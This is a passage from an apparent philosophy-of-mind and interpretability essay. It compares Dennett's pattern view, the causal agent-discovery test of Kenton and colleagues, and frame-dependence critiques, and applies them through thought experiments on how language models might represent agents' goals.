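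Different observers may also find different patterns. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, for instance about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each treats their own failures as noise. If neither theory does better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Observers can then choose either, but they can't choose just any theory, because they would lose money betting on a bad one. Dennett uses this constraint to distinguish folk psychology from astrology.

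Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse heading for some cheese could want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also doubt that an agent's goal has to be inside it. If a mouse has learned to look only for something yellow, its surroundings are part of what makes cheese its goal. These are good reasons to distrust a probe labelled "wants cheese", but an experiment can often help. For example, offering the mouse a yellow sponge would test whether it looks for cheese or for anything yellow.

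The argument from patterns also faces a problem when we apply it to a sequence model. Dennett is asking whether Ella's beliefs have to be structures in her head, but a model that predicts Ella is in Brown's position. Even if her wish for lobster is only a pattern in what she does, Brown must have some way of using that pattern, and we can ask how he does it. We can likewise ask which of a network's activations change its predictions about Ella. A follower of Dennett could reply that Brown's opinion of Ella is also only a pattern in his bets, but that reply concerns what it is for Brown to have an opinion, and it does not make the question about activations a mistake.

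Goldstein and Levinstein compare this tradition, which they call *interpretationism*, with *representationalism*, which holds that a belief must be an internal state with the right effects. They ask whether chatbots themselves have beliefs and desires, and leave the question open. They consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that they do, since a small change in a prompt can make a chatbot behave quite differently. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent. This answer is easy to accept for represented agents, because a model that can continue anybody's text should behave differently when the text is about somebody else. Goldstein and Levinstein also expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internals.

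The philosopher Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's state. This brings the two approaches closer together, because it is close to the rule that a probe should be simple. With a long enough program, someone could read Ella's beliefs into the weather, just as a powerful probe can do the inference itself.

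### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to definitions that consider only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and so seem to be trying to stop the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

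Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice on the floor, it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose the probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left.

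Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They change how one part of the world works and check whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes too. Then they repeat the experiment with the mouse's choice disconnected from everything it normally affects. If the rule no longer changes, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences. A further check separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is a means to the goal of getting the cheese.

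By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms. The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Most trained networks are like the thermostat, since their weights no longer change. But a frozen network can still predict an agent that adapts. Researchers could describe the mouse's world to a language model, move the cheese in the description, and see whether the predicted mouse changes direction. This would help distinguish a represented goal from a habit, but it would not show where in the network the goal is represented.

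The causal definition still depends partly on Dennett's observer. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables a researcher includes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that the procedure used by Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in a model like that of the mouse only if the model has explicit variables for how each part works, even though the model is essentially the same without them. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a graded measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal.

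Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that all four conditions depend on the observer's choices. For example, when someone feels their way with a stick, the agent's boundary could include or exclude the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having the goal of 20°. They call the observer's choices arbitrary and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

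"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because once two researchers have agreed on the variables and on how to change them, the mouse's behaviour determines whether their experiment finds an agent. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a good frame, and their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. Researchers looking for represented agents should therefore state which agents and which properties they are looking for before they report finding them.

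### Four difficult cases

The disagreements become clearer in cases where the same predictions could come from different mechanisms, or the same mechanism could be interpreted in different ways. According to the argument from many mechanisms, a probe or an edit could succeed or fail in any of these cases, because accurate predictions don't show which mechanism produced them. The other views have more specific consequences.

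| Case | If prediction needs compact information | If agents are patterns | On the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table that predicts perfectly | A probe finds the agent's goal, and one edit changes it | The goal is real even if probes and edits find nothing | The table is not an agent, though the visitor it predicts may be |
| An unseen puppeteer | A probe finds the puppeteer's mood, and editing it affects every puppet | A probe finds something useful for prediction, which observers may interpret in several ways | The puppets seem to make decisions if the researcher leaves out the puppeteer |
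| A team that acts as one | A probe finds one record, and editing it redirects the whole team | There is one agent or several, depending on which description is more useful | There may be several agents in a detailed model and one in a coarse model |
| Two agents with identical goals | A probe finds one goal, and editing it redirects both | There are two agents if their behaviour needs two descriptions | The procedure finds one agent, wrongly |

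A lookup table for the hall with two doors could list every possible 20-step walk with the correct probabilities for the next step. With three options per step, it would need 3²⁰ rows, or about 3.5 billion. The probabilities depend only on how many more steps went left than right, which can take just 41 values, but the table stores them separately for each walk.

A linear probe on the table could only learn a separate weight for each row, so it would be useless on rows left out of its training. Editing one row would change only one prediction, so to make the table predict the right door instead of the left for a visitor, an experimenter would have to rewrite every row the visitor might still reach. The argument from compact information is therefore wrong about the table, which predicts perfectly in every situation it covers but contains nothing compact.

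By Dennett's criterion, the goal is a real pattern in the table's contents, because a couple of sentences about visitors who want one door or the other would replace billions of rows. This is a reasonable description of the table, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the goal.

We can repair the argument from compact information by limiting the predictor's size. A language model has far too few parameters to store every possible text, so it has to exploit some regularities. But it might do this with thousands of local rules, as some researchers have suggested for Othello-GPT, rather than with one record for each agent.

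Suppose a puppeteer controls two puppets and is either lively or tired for the whole show, with equal probability. At every beat of the music, each puppet jumps with probability 0.8 if the puppeteer is lively and 0.2 if tired. A model sees only the puppets. Each jump by either puppet multiplies the odds that the puppeteer is lively by 4, and each failure to jump divides them by 4. The model therefore needs only one tally for both puppets to track these odds, the number of jumps minus the number of failures to jump.

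A probe for the puppeteer's mood would find this tally, and raising the tally should make both puppets jump more. The argument from compact information holds in this case. But the tally would predict the puppets equally well if they had no puppeteer and shared a battery that was either fresh or nearly flat, so nothing in the model would make the tally represent a person.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar case, an intelligent octopus that listens to messages passing along a cable between two islands it can't see. They suggest that a capable enough listener could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but take no position on whether the octopus represents what is on the islands. Such hypotheses improve predictions only if different causes have different effects. For example, a puppeteer has only two hands, so one of three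 puppets always hangs limp, whereas puppets powered by a battery could all move at once. A model trained on the puppeteer's shows could predict them better by representing something more like a puppeteer. Researchers could test for this by making the limp puppet move and checking whether the model predicts that another will drop.

If a researcher leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the effects as decisions. A researcher who didn't know about the puppeteer in a puppet show would therefore conclude that the puppets choose when to jump. Including the puppeteer's hands would move the decisions to the hands. Here the choice of variables changes who the agent is, which is the best evidence for Abel and colleagues' claim.

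Kenton and colleagues analyse a common kind of learning system with two parts. A *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* uses those estimates to pick an action. The actor aims for the highest estimate and the critic for accurate estimates, so a detailed causal model contains two agents with different goals. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's estimates contains one agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

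A predictor could also represent two agents with either one record or two. Suppose Ann and Ben are carrying a piano across the hall. If the model's data show them only with the piano, one record of where the piano is going is enough, and steering that record should change the predicted direction of both people. Separate records become useful if the data also show each of them walking alone, or one losing their grip while the other holds on. The number of records would then depend on how the two behave in the data, as well as on how many people there are. Researchers could test for separate records by having Ann see an obstacle that Ben misses. If the model predicts that only Ann will slow down, it must distinguish them in some way, although it may still keep one record of their destination.

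In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human and both have the same goal, but only the human knows its details. The robot has to learn them by watching. When Kenton and colleagues ran their procedure on this example, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent, which they count as an error. The procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it can't separate two agents who share a goal. The researchers suggest that a future version might tell such agents apart by what each can remember.

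Anybody who searched a network only for goals could make the same mistake. The human and the robot differ in what they know, so a probe for beliefs should distinguish them even if a probe for goals can't. This is also the most natural reading of Dennett's view, since no single set of beliefs would predict both well.

How the goals came to be identical also matters. If Ann and Ben both happen to want the left door, but other pairs in the training data wanted different doors, training would favour storing a separate goal for each agent. Swapping Ann's and Ben's goals would change nothing, so an experimenter should instead set Ann's goal to the right door and check whether Ben still heads left. If every pair in the training data shared a goal, the model would need only one record of it, and the same edit would probably send both agents right. Researchers could then separate Ann from Ben only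 by other hidden properties, such as how fast each one walks. If those matched as well, the two would differ only in position, which is already in the model's input.
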